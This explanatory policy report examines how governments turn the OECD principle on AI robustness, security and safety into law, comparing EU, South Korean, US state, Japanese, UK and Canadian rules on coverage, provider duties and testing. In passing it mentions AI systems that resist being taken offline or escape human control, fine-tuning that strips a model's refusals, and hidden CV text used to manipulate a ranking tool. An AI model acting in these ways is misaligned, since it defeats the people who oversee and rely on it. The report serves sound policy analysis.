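# Putting the OECD AI Principle on robustness, security and safety into national policy

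## What the OECD commitment says and what force it has

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental organisation through which 38 countries, most of them high-income democracies, compare policies and agree on common standards. In May 2019 its members adopted a Recommendation on artificial intelligence, the first AI standard agreed between governments. Under Principle 1.4, on robustness, security and safety, an AI system should work properly and not expose people to unreasonable risk at any stage from design to retirement.

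More than 50 experts from government, business, trade unions, universities and civil society did the preparatory work in four meetings between September 2018 and February 2019. The OECD's announcement, republished in AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), listed the 36 countries that were then OECD members, plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. Agence Europe noted that the United States signed and China did not. Governments that have signed up are called Adherents, whether or not they are OECD members. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, a post about the 2024 revision, counted 47 Adherents, including the European Union, and the OECD overview page still gives that figure. The total may now be 48, because Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025) counted Saudi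 Arabia as one of ten Adherents from outside the OECD.

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) has two parts. Section 1 contains five principles for everyone who builds or runs AI: it should benefit people and the planet; it should respect the law, human rights and democracy; people should be able to find out when they are dealing with it and how it reaches its results; it should be robust, secure and safe; and those who build or run it should answer for how it works. Section 2 contains five recommendations to governments, on research funding, the digital ecosystem, the policy environment, skills and jobs, and international co-operation. Adherents take on both parts, since they also agree to "promote and implement" the Section 1 principles.

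China endorsed Principle 1.4 through the G20, a group of large economies to which it belongs. In June 2019, G20 ministers attached a set of G20 AI Principles to their joint statement, with wording taken from the OECD text, and called them non-binding (G20, 2019). They supported Section 1 but only took note of Section 2, so they endorsed the 2019 wording of Principle 1.4 but not the OECD's advice on national policy.

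### What an Adherent has promised

Principle 1.4 is part of an OECD Recommendation, which has no legal force. An OECD Decision, by contrast, binds every member that did not abstain when the Council, the OECD's governing body, adopted it. The OECD describes a Recommendation as a political commitment, with an expectation that Adherents "will do their best to implement" it. A government that does nothing about Principle 1.4 therefore breaks no treaty, and the OECD cannot punish it. Instituto Talanoa's *Enhancing Brazil´s environmental regulatory effectiveness* (2023), a policy brief on a different group of OECD instruments, makes the general point that none of them carries sanctions and that their influence comes from the peer pressure governments feel when their performance is compared and published.

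For AI, that pressure comes from a survey and a periodic report. Twice a year, national contact points report their AI policies to a public OECD database. The Digital Policy Committee, the body of government delegates in charge of the Recommendation, also reports to the Council on how Adherents are carrying it out. Its first report, in 2024, was broadly favourable. The next is due within five years of the 2024 revision, and later ones may be up to ten years apart. This is a slow cycle for a technology that changes every few months, and the database depends on what governments choose to submit. Salzman's *The OECD's Role in International Law* (2011) takes a more generous view of the method, describing OECD committees as "useful talking shops" in which countries learn from one another's successes and difficulties.

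Countries that want to join the OECD face firmer requirements. Under the accession roadmap that the OECD (2024) adopted for Argentina in March 2024, a candidate must accept every substantive OECD instrument in force, subject only to agreed reservations. Argentina has to assess its laws and practices against each instrument that applies to all members, including Recommendations and instruments it has already signed. OECD committees, including the Digital Policy Committee, then judge whether Argentina is willing and able to implement these instruments, and each committee lists the reforms that Argentina must adopt before the committee will finish its review. The existing members decide unanimously whether to invite Argentina to join. Argentina signed the AI Recommendation in 2019, and as a candidate it has to show what it has done to implement it.

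In its post on the revision, the OECD defends the principles' non-binding status on the grounds that it lets governments fit them to national conditions and move at a pace they can manage. That freedom also allows national approaches to diverge. The Recommendation calls for interoperable rules across borders, but according to the legal commentary in JD Supra's *AI Watch*, it is unclear whether such urging can limit the spread of differing national approaches.

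### The wording of Principle 1.4

Under Principle 1.4, AI systems should be "robust, secure and safe". The Recommendation defines an AI system and its lifecycle but none of these three words. The OECD's explanatory web page, *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, describes robustness as the ability to withstand adverse conditions, "including digital security risks". This makes security part of robustness, which is awkward for policymakers because different specialists handle the two and different authorities often supervise them. Narrower definitions are easier to work with. Robustness is a system's ability to keep working properly under errors, unusual inputs or changed conditions. Security is the protection of a system, its data and its model against attack, tampering and theft. Safety is the absence of unreasonable risk of harm from a system, whether it works or fails.

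A driver-assistance system lacks robustness if it misreads a snow-covered road sign, and it lacks security if a stranger can alter its software remotely. Either weakness can make the car unsafe, and the OECD uses connected cars and home appliances to explain why it treats robustness, security and safety together. But a system can be robust and secure without being safe, such as a chatbot that reliably gives correct instructions for making a poison and runs on servers nobody can break into.

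These properties should hold "throughout their entire lifecycle". The Recommendation's definition of the lifecycle has seven phases:

- planning and design
- collecting and processing data
- building a model or adapting an existing one
- testing, evaluation, verification and validation
- release or deployment
- operation and monitoring
- retirement

Developers often repeat phases or take them out of order, and an operator may decide to retire a system at any point while it is in use. A government that checks a system only once, at the moment of sale, covers one of the seven phases in the definition.

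The principle covers a system's behaviour in normal use, "foreseeable use or misuse", and "other adverse conditions", so a developer is responsible for more than the intended use. It contains no test for what is foreseeable, which depends on who is judging and when. A careful specialist will anticipate misuse that an ordinary user would not, and a trick that nobody had thought of at release becomes foreseeable once somebody has published it. Governments therefore have to decide whose foresight counts and whether the duty grows as knowledge does. This is hardest for general-purpose models, because no developer can list all their possible uses.

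In all these conditions systems should "function appropriately" and pose no "unreasonable" safety or security risk. The word "unreasonable" implies that some risk is acceptable, but the principle gives no figure or method for deciding how much. According to the OECD's explanatory page, existing laws such as consumer protection rules already identify which safety risks are unreasonable, and governments, in consultation with those affected, must determine how far these laws apply to AI. Existing law may already settle much of the question for a toy or a car with AI inside, but there may be no product-safety threshold to borrow for a hiring tool or a chatbot, in which case someone has to write one.

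The next clause, which dates from 2024, concerns systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour". Mechanisms should be in place, "as appropriate", so that such systems "can be overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed". Undesired behaviour is enough for the clause to apply, without proof of harm. The word "safely" matters because withdrawing a system can itself hurt people, for instance when a hospital has come to depend on it. How much a government must do depends on the phrase "as appropriate", which allows it to require an emergency stop for an industrial robot but not for a spelling checker. A government could also use the phrase to excuse having done very little, and the Recommendation supplies no standard by which another Adherent could prove it wrong.

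The subjects of Principle 1.4 are "AI systems" and "mechanisms", and it assigns no tasks to any particular company or authority. Elsewhere, the Recommendation calls on all "AI actors", meaning those who play an active part in the AI system lifecycle, to implement the principles "according to their respective roles". Legislators need finer categories. The two most useful are the provider, who develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market or into service, and the deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system is a deployer, and the firm that built it is the provider. Because the OECD has not divided the work of Principle 1.4 between providers and deployers, governments have to do so.

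### What changed in 2024

The OECD revised the Recommendation twice. In November 2023 it updated the definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that it covers generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. In May 2024 it revised the principles, changing the text of Principle 1.4 but keeping its title.

| Subject | 2019 text of 1.4 | 2024 text of 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Functioning and risk | Systems function appropriately and pose no "unreasonable safety risk" | The same, extended to "safety and/or security risks" |
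| Traceability | AI actors keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable | Moved to Principle 1.5 |
| Risk management | AI actors manage risk systematically in each lifecycle phase | Moved to Principle 1.5, with a longer list of risks |
| Override, repair, decommissioning | Absent | Mechanisms in place "as appropriate" |
| Information integrity | Absent | Mechanisms in place "where technically feasible" |

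In its report to the Council on the Recommendation's first five years, the OECD (2024) explained that traceability (keeping records that allow someone to reconstruct how a system came to an output) and systematic risk management belonged in Principle 1.5, on accountability, because they apply to all the principles and to every phase of the lifecycle. The argument is sound, but the move removed the only two paragraphs with instructions for AI actors from Principle 1.4.

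The revision also makes compliance harder to measure. Giardini and Fritz (2024), in *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles*, had been matching 74 kinds of regulatory requirement around the world to the OECD principles. After the revision, they reassigned risk assessment, risk management and risk monitoring to Principle 1.5 and matched data security and incident notification to 1.4. The share of requirements under 1.4 fell by 7 percent overall and by 19 percent in Canada, although no country had changed its law. Anyone who counts only measures under 1.4 will therefore miss much of what governments do about safety. The OECD's explanatory page for 1.4 still presents traceability and risk management as the ways to meet it. Principles 1.4 and 1.5 are best read together, as implied by the Recommendation's instruction to consider the principles as a whole.

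The override clause has a different origin. The OECD report traced it to discussions of the risk that humans could lose control of AI systems. That risk was a main topic at the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom convened in November 2023, and it was on the agenda of the summits then planned in Korea and France. The OECD's post on the revision instead describes the principles as addressing "tangible" risks such as cyberattacks, misuse and privacy violations "rather than hypothetical scenarios". The clause covers both kinds of risk, from a faulty chatbot that its operator needs to take offline to a system that resists being taken offline. The OECD's summary of the revision specifies "human interaction" as the means of intervention, but the clause does not, so an automatic shutdown would also satisfy it.

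Unlike the rest of the principle, the information-integrity clause concerns AI's effect on public knowledge more than whether a system works. According to its report, the OECD added the clause because convincing synthetic content was spreading and false information can harm democratic processes. Information integrity here means that people can still obtain accurate, evidence-based and plural information. Labelling AI-generated images would be one way to support it. The clause applies only "where technically feasible", and any measure must respect freedom of expression. A companion passage in Principle 1.2 deals with misinformation and disinformation directly.

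### From the wording to duties

Principle 1.4 does not contain the words "test", "monitor" or "incident". Most of the duties that governments now base on it are inferences from its text, some stronger than others.

Governments first have to choose a policy instrument. Adherents undertake to "promote and implement" the principle, which they can do through a statute or, arguably, a guideline. Section 2 narrows the choice only slightly, recommending that governments review and adapt their regulatory frameworks and prefer approaches that fix the outcome but leave the method flexible. Because the principle assigns no roles, governments have to decide at the same time which systems and organisations the rules cover.

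The list of conditions implies that someone must test the system, because nobody can responsibly claim that it functions appropriately under misuse and adverse conditions without having tried it under them. The lifecycle includes a phase for this testing. However, this does not show that the state must require the tests or that an outsider must carry them out. A government could instead make providers pay for the harm their systems cause and let them decide how much testing is prudent.

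The principle has explicitly included security as a goal since 2019, when the text already used the word "secure". In 2024 the OECD added security risks to the risks that must not be unreasonable. Governments still have to specify what a provider must protect and against whom.

The commitment supports monitoring in two places. The phrase "throughout their entire lifecycle" includes operation, and the override clause depends on monitoring because an operator cannot act on undesired behaviour it has not noticed. The text explicitly includes the power to stop, repair or withdraw a system, so policymakers can treat monitoring and intervention as one task, since monitoring is of little use without the means to act on the results.

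Incident reporting has the least support in the text. The word "incident" does not appear in the Recommendation, and the OECD has defined it in separate work. Principle 1.4 implies that whoever runs a system must learn of its failures, but a duty to report them to the authorities requires a further argument. One provider's model may run inside thousands of other organisations, and if the first to notice a fault keeps quiet, the others cannot repair the system or switch it off. A government that never hears of failures also cannot judge which risks are unreasonable. Giardini and Fritz made the same connection when they placed incident notification under Principle 1.4, but an Adherent could still defensibly read the text as not implying a duty to report.

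## Choosing the legal instrument, the systems covered and who is responsible

Principle 1.4 leaves governments to choose a legal instrument, decide which systems and companies it covers, and divide responsibility between those who build AI and those who use it. They have to make these choices before they write any duty to test, secure or report, and each choice affects the others. For example, a law on hiring software almost certainly needs rules for employers, which a law for the developers of the largest models does not need.

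### The instrument

A general AI law is the most ambitious option. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages until 2028. South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government note for exporters. Such a law gives every sector the same definitions and covers uses that no existing regulator oversees. It also takes a lot of preparation, because companies cannot be confident that they comply until there are authorities and technical standards for products as different as surgical robots and CV-screening software.

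A general law can still be mild. South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly 20,000 US dollars, and the science ministry has promised not to impose any fines for at least a year. Yoo (2026) reported for the news service MLex that this grace period also covers fact-finding investigations, although Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that the ministry can still issue corrective orders. *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes ministry documents describing the aim as an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". That title is harsh for such a new law, but no company will pay a fine under it before late January 2027.

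California and New York have legislated only for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Amendments brought it close to the Californian text, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. A frontier law is comparatively quick to write and applies to a handful of companies that can afford to comply, but it does not address badly built ordinary systems. State laws also carry a political risk, because President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.

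Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, commits the state to supporting AI and allows it to investigate problems and advise companies, but contains no penalties. The safety advice is in separate voluntary guidelines for business. Officials can revise these guidelines much faster than a legislature can amend a statute, but a company that ignores them risks only its reputation.

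The United Kingdom relies on existing regulators. A 2023 white paper gave them five principles to apply, including "safety, security and robustness". A medicines or aviation regulator already knows its field and can take a dangerous product off the market, so the state does not need to create a new authority. General-purpose models fit this arrangement badly because they belong to no sector. The government promised binding rules for the most powerful models in July 2024 but had introduced no bill by the end of 2025. Australia has taken a similar approach. It proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in September 2024, then dropped them in favour of existing law in its National AI Plan of December 2025. Brazil may instead adopt a general AI law. Its Senate passed a bill in December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies had not voted on it a year later.

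A government can also start by regulating its own use of AI. Since 2019 a Canadian directive has required federal departments to assess automated decision systems before using them and to apply safeguards according to a four-level scale of impact. A wider Canadian AI bill lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. In the United States, an April 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget requires federal agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" uses of AI. The executive can adopt such rules without a vote in the legislature, and suppliers that want government contracts have to take them into account. The rules do not otherwise cover private developers and employers.

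Each of these instruments leaves gaps when compared with Principle 1.4, which covers all AI systems throughout their lifecycle. The EU comes closest in breadth, but most of its duties concern listed uses and general-purpose models. A country with capable regulators but little money may achieve more, and sooner, with sector law and procurement rules than with a general act it lacks the staff to enforce.

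### A voluntary code under a binding law

Policymakers can also combine instruments. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models are brief, so independent experts drafted a code of practice that translates them into concrete measures. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is relevant only to providers of the most advanced models. The OECD's policy database entry, *EU General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice* (2026), classes the code as "co-regulatory". This is more accurate than "voluntary", because companies may decline to sign but must obey the Act either way. Signatories can show compliance by following the code, while other companies must persuade the Commission that another method is adequate.

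The code has less legal weight than a harmonised standard, a European technical standard that gives whoever follows it a presumption of compliance. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have judged the code adequate, but following it creates no such presumption. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026, says that the Commission presents the code as comparable to harmonised standards. The Commission had not yet requested any such standards for general-purpose models.

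Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that 26 companies were among the first to sign, in August 2025, and that Meta had refused because it believed the code restricted innovation. By September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. The best-known Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, were not on the list.

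### Coverage by use, computation or size

The EU and South Korea both regulate AI by use. In EU law, a system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its purpose is listed in Annex III of the AI Act, which covers eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. South Korea's equivalent is "high-impact" AI. According to the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee, a system must operate in a listed area and be likely to significantly affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights. Both lists can grow without a new statute. The European Commission can amend Annex III, and a South Korean presidential decree can add areas, according to CSET's translation of the *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*.

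Regulating AI by use places obligations on the uses that can harm people. This approach is less suited to a general-purpose model, which has no single use, and it leads to disputes over which systems belong in each category. The EU has already changed the boundary of one category. This year's amendment to the AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adds a rule that software used only for convenience or performance optimisation is not a safety component. The exclusion does not apply if the software's failure would endanger health and safety.

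Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the usual criterion for frontier duties. A developer can calculate it before release, and it is harder to dispute than a judgement about danger. But it is a rough proxy. As training methods improve, developers can obtain the same abilities with fewer operations, so the models that fall below a fixed threshold become more capable over time.

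Legislators have given training-computation thresholds different legal effects. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on general-purpose models, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to be among the most capable and to pose systemic risk. The provider may contest this, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold. South Korea's threshold is at least 10^26 operations, which Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) confirms is a cumulative total. According to Eichen, the model must also represent the state of the art and be capable of widespread, significant harm. California uses computation alone, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning.

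Laws usually use company size as a second filter. California reserves its heavier duties for frontier developers whose annual revenue, with affiliates, exceeds 500 million dollars. South Korea requires foreign companies without a local address to appoint a representative once they pass a threshold for revenue or daily users. The EU applies its rules to small firms but lets them file simpler documentation. Size limits protect companies that cannot afford a compliance department, but they are harder to defend for frontier models, because a start-up with little revenue can release a model as dangerous as a large company's.

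### A model and a hiring tool under the same laws

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model with 3×10^25 operations. That is three times the EU threshold but 30 percent of the figure used in South Korea and California, so the company has no frontier duties in those two places. If it offers the model in the EU, it must notify the Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model reaches the threshold or the company learns that it will. The company can argue in the notification that the model is less capable than its training compute would lead one to expect. If the Commission disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, and publishing the model under an open-source licence does not remove them.

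A tool that ranks job applicants may have been trained with too little computation for the frontier laws to cover it. The EU still classes it as high-risk because of its purpose, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example. A provider can claim an exemption for a listed system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a preparatory task, but not for one that profiles individuals, as a tool that ranks applicants normally does.

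South Korea also lists employment decisions, but whether a system is covered depends more on how the employer uses it. Eichen reports that under the ministry's guidelines a system is generally not high-impact if a person with proper authority substantively reviews its output and makes the final decision. If the review is only a formality, the system is likely to be covered. The EU instead classifies the tool as high-risk and then requires human oversight. The South Korean rule gives employers a reason to keep people in charge, but an inspector would have to find out how closely recruiters read the system's rankings.

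| Rules | Model trained with 3×10^25 operations | Tool that ranks job applicants |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumed to pose systemic risk | High-risk, with most duties from December 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Below the frontier threshold | High-impact, unless a person genuinely decides |
| California's SB 53 | Below the threshold | Not covered, but state employment rules apply |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Below the threshold | Not covered, but New York City requires bias audits |
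| Japan's guidelines | Voluntary | Voluntary, alongside employment law |
| UK sector regulation | No dedicated statute | Equality and data-protection law |
| Canadian and US federal rules | Only through government use | Only when a government body uses it |

Many large systems will fall into more than one category. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that a system can be both high-performance and high-impact, in which case both sets of duties apply.

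### Dividing the work between provider and deployer

The EU places most duties for high-risk systems on the provider, which designs, tests and documents the system. The deployer has to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and watch how it performs. The duties are divided this way because a retailer that buys a hiring tool, for example, usually cannot inspect the training data or change the model.

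South Korea divides responsibility more evenly. Its law sets five main duties for high-impact AI: risk management, explanation, user protection, human supervision and documentation. Eichen describes how the guidelines split these duties between the "developer" and the "AI-using business operator" based on the stage each controls. The developer looks for risks in the data and training, while the operator looks for risks that arise from its own setting and customers. An operator that has not materially changed the system may adopt the developer's measures for risk management, explanation and user protection, but it remains responsible for supervision and documentation.

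These roles do not match the European ones. An AI-using operator is a company that provides AI products or services to users with technology obtained from someone else. A recruitment platform clearly fits this definition, but an employer that runs a purchased tool on its own applicants fits it less clearly, although in the EU that employer is plainly a deployer. The question does not arise in California and New York, which place all their frontier duties on developers.

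When one party is mainly responsible, as in the EU, an authority knows whom to approach first. South Korea's division of responsibility accounts better for failures that begin in use, such as when an employer applies a tool to jobs nobody tested it for, but it also lets two companies blame each other more easily. A government that copies either model should decide early who must hand over which information, since each party needs information from the other to do its share.

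The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, also divides supervision between national authorities and the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The AI Office has sole authority over most systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, and over AI built into very large online platforms. National authorities supervise most of the rest. For example, the AI Office would supervise a hiring tool that OpenAI built on its own model and sold, but a national authority would supervise an independent vendor's tool built on the same model.

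### When a deployer changes the system

Under the current law, as given in the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer in the EU becomes a provider, with all of a provider's duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A modification is substantial if the initial conformity assessment (the check before sale that a system meets the Act's requirements) did not foresee it, and if it either affects compliance or changes the intended purpose.

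*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) applies these rules to a retailer that has bought a tool to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer's personnel department starts to use the tool for internal promotions, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a function that analyses video recordings of candidates. Unless the assessment already covered all these changes, the retailer has probably made a substantial modification and become the provider. The paper's series received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others, but its examples are sound regardless of the sponsors' interests.

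Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might extend the tool to all its vacancies, retrain it each year on recent applications, or lower the cut-off score through a menu the vendor supplied. Each could alter who gets an interview without anyone changing the code. Schnurr notes that much depends on how broadly the vendor defined the original assessment. A vendor that covers many foreseeable changes does more work before sale but spares its customers a new assessment later.

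General-purpose systems do not even have an initial assessment to serve as a point of reference. A firm that builds a CV filter on a licensed chatbot changes the chatbot's purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It is much less clear whether a company becomes a provider when its personnel staff ask its general assistant to summarise CVs and compare candidates. A strict reading would turn a great many employers into providers, while a lenient one would leave real selection decisions outside the rules. AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, make the problem worse because they may begin sorting applicants even though nobody deployed them for that purpose.

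The 2026 amendment improved the position of a company that becomes a provider. The original provider no longer counts as the provider of that system, but it must now supply adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing, and it can be fined if it doesn't. But the original provider owes none of this help if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. If a chatbot company puts that in its terms of use, a customer that builds a hiring tool anyway has every duty of a provider but cannot demand this help. The customer still has other ways to get information. Article 25 separately requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of any AI system or model built into it to agree in writing on the necessary information and technical access. According to the European Commission, providers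 of general-purpose models must also document their models' capabilities and limitations for companies that build on them, with an exemption for some open-source models.

Different rules govern changes to a general-purpose model itself. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the AI Act does not address who is responsible when another company fine-tunes such a model, so the Commission addressed this in guidelines. A company that modifies a model becomes the provider if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute, but it need only document the modification. For the model in the example above, a third is 10^25 operations. According to the law firm Freshfields, a company that cannot find out or estimate the original figure should use a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3×10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk.

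Very few companies will reach either figure. The Commission intended this so that others could build on existing models freely, but computation is a poor measure of how a modification affects safety. A small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusal to help with dangerous requests. South Korea's guidelines cover some changes that need little computation. Eichen's examples of modifications that can shift frontier duties to a downstream company include retraining at least a third of the parameters (the numerical values a model learns) and fine-tuning that alters the model's risk profile. Ordinary fine-tuning often adjusts all the parameters with a tiny fraction of the original computation, so it could count as such a modification in South Korea but not in the EU. The difference matters only for models above South Korea's higher threshold, and neither set of guidelines is legally binding.

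### The EU timetable and the argument over delay

The AI Act was originally due to apply generally from 2 August 2026, with an extra year for high-risk AI in regulated products. The European Parliament approved an amendment in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The amendment came into force on 27 July, six days before the original start date.

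| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first bans on prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models; rules on governance, assessment bodies and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules; the Commission can enforce general-purpose model duties, including with fines |
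| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking of synthetic content by systems on sale before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models on sale before August 2025; each member state should have a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for trying out AI |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring |
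| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The EU therefore already enforces its rules for frontier models, but the rules for the hiring tool will not apply for another year. The amendment postponed the rules for listed uses by sixteen months and those for regulated products by twelve.

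Legislators gave two main reasons in the amendment's preamble for delaying the high-risk duties. Technical standards, national authorities and assessment bodies were late, and starting on time would have raised costs for companies that had no agreed way to show compliance. The standards were indeed late. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, with the rest still in development. Legislators also wrote that the changes do not reduce protection, which is hard to accept for the months when the high-risk duties do not apply.

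Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels merely gave itself more time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment left those demands in place. Someone who wants stronger protection could also complain of lost time, but draw the opposite conclusion. The amendment did make some substantive changes. It moved machinery to its own safety law and made the duties to share information firmer. But Raposo is right that the central requirements did not change, as Parliament itself emphasised that the Act's main provisions remain.

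The value of the extra time depends on whether the missing standards are ready before it runs out. The Commission had proposed to link the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and guidance. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, chose fixed dates instead, as Schnurr recounts. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but if the standards are late again, legislators will have to let the duties begin without them or postpone a second time.

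The delay also has effects that last beyond the new start dates. The high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the start date. Under the amendment, one lawful sale before that date also exempts later copies of the same type and model. A vendor that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling it to private employers for years without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't change the design significantly. Vendors update most AI products frequently, so the value of the exemption will depend on whether authorities treat routine retraining as a significant design change.

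## Testing before release

A vendor that plans to sell a hiring tool in the EU in December 2027 has to know well before then how to test it. A testing duty has five steps: stating what the system is for and how people may misuse it, choosing measures and pass marks, testing under normal and adverse conditions, recording the results, and deciding whether to release the system. Governments specify these steps unevenly. *AI Robustness, Security and Safety* (Giardini, Jenzer and Pagnacco, 2024) compares the national rules that implement Principle 1.4 and finds that requirements vary between jurisdictions, and that even shared requirements differ in detail.

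Five sets of rules represent the range fairly well. Articles 9 and 15 of the EU AI Act bind providers of high-risk systems, while the EU code of practice covers the most capable general-purpose models. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, is voluntary and suits any kind of AI. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments. Singapore's government launched AI Verify, a voluntary testing framework with free software, in 2022.

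### Intended use and foreseeable misuse

The risk-management rules in the European Commission's *Article 9* require providers of high-risk systems to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the systems as intended. Providers must also evaluate the risks that may arise from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and consider whether the systems are likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups.

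CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, are drafting the standards that should turn these rules into practical instructions. Their draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) includes whatever the provider claims in its sales material in the intended purpose. A vendor that advertises its hiring tool for internal promotions would therefore have to test it for promotions too. Misuse can be deliberate or accidental, and can result from interaction with other AI systems. The vendor would have to consider recruiters who reject everyone below a cut-off without reading their CVs, and applicants whose AI software adds hidden text to a CV to raise its rank.

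Article 9 covers only the risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or by supplying technical information. It also leaves unclear whether providers must reduce the risks of misuse. The provision that requires risk-reduction measures refers only to the risks of intended use, but a later paragraph on selecting those measures refers to all the risks the provider has evaluated. Principle 1.4 explicitly includes misuse, so a government that borrows from Article 9 would do well to state that the required measures must cover it.

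NIST asks for similar information in a part of its framework called Map, where an organisation records the system's purposes, users and setting. Canadian departments answer a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and their score determines which of four impact levels applies to the system. General-purpose models have no single intended use, so the EU code of practice requires every signatory to assess whether its model could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, assist serious cyberattacks, manipulate people on a large scale, or escape human control.

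### Measures and pass marks

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". Setting the thresholds beforehand matters because a provider could otherwise choose a pass mark that its results already meet. The Act sets no figures for these thresholds. The European Commission's *Article 15* calls for an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and requires the provider to declare the accuracy level and the metrics used in the instructions for use. The Commission's task is to encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods.

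The draft standard on risk management doesn't supply the figures either. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify what level is acceptable. This is defensible because the standard has to cover both hiring software and medical devices, and no single error rate could suit both. But each provider then sets the threshold that its own system must meet. An authority that finds the threshold too low can point to the state of the art, which the draft tells providers to take into account, but it has no number to enforce. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies shortcomings in Article 15 and calls for standards and benchmarks to connect its legal terms with the concepts that machine-learning researchers use.

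The other four sets of rules have no general pass marks either. NIST explicitly does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate. Signatories of the EU code define their own tiers of risk, largely by what a model can do, and must leave a safety margin below the level they consider unacceptable. AI Verify reports scores without declaring that a system has passed. Canada's directive bases the amount of scrutiny on a system's impact level but sets no required level of performance.

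### How late the European standards are

A harmonised standard brings the presumption of conformity once CEN and CENELEC have published it and the European Commission has checked it against the Act and cited it in the EU's Official Journal. Only one standard, EN 18286, has been both published and cited. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its citation to 14 October. The standard covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires, meaning the provider's internal procedures, and does not specify how robust a product has to be.

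| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published July 2026, cited October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management, including testing | Draft of May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft in enquiry since May 2026 |
| EN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Work began August 2026 |
| EN 18229-5 | Robustness | Work began August 2026 |

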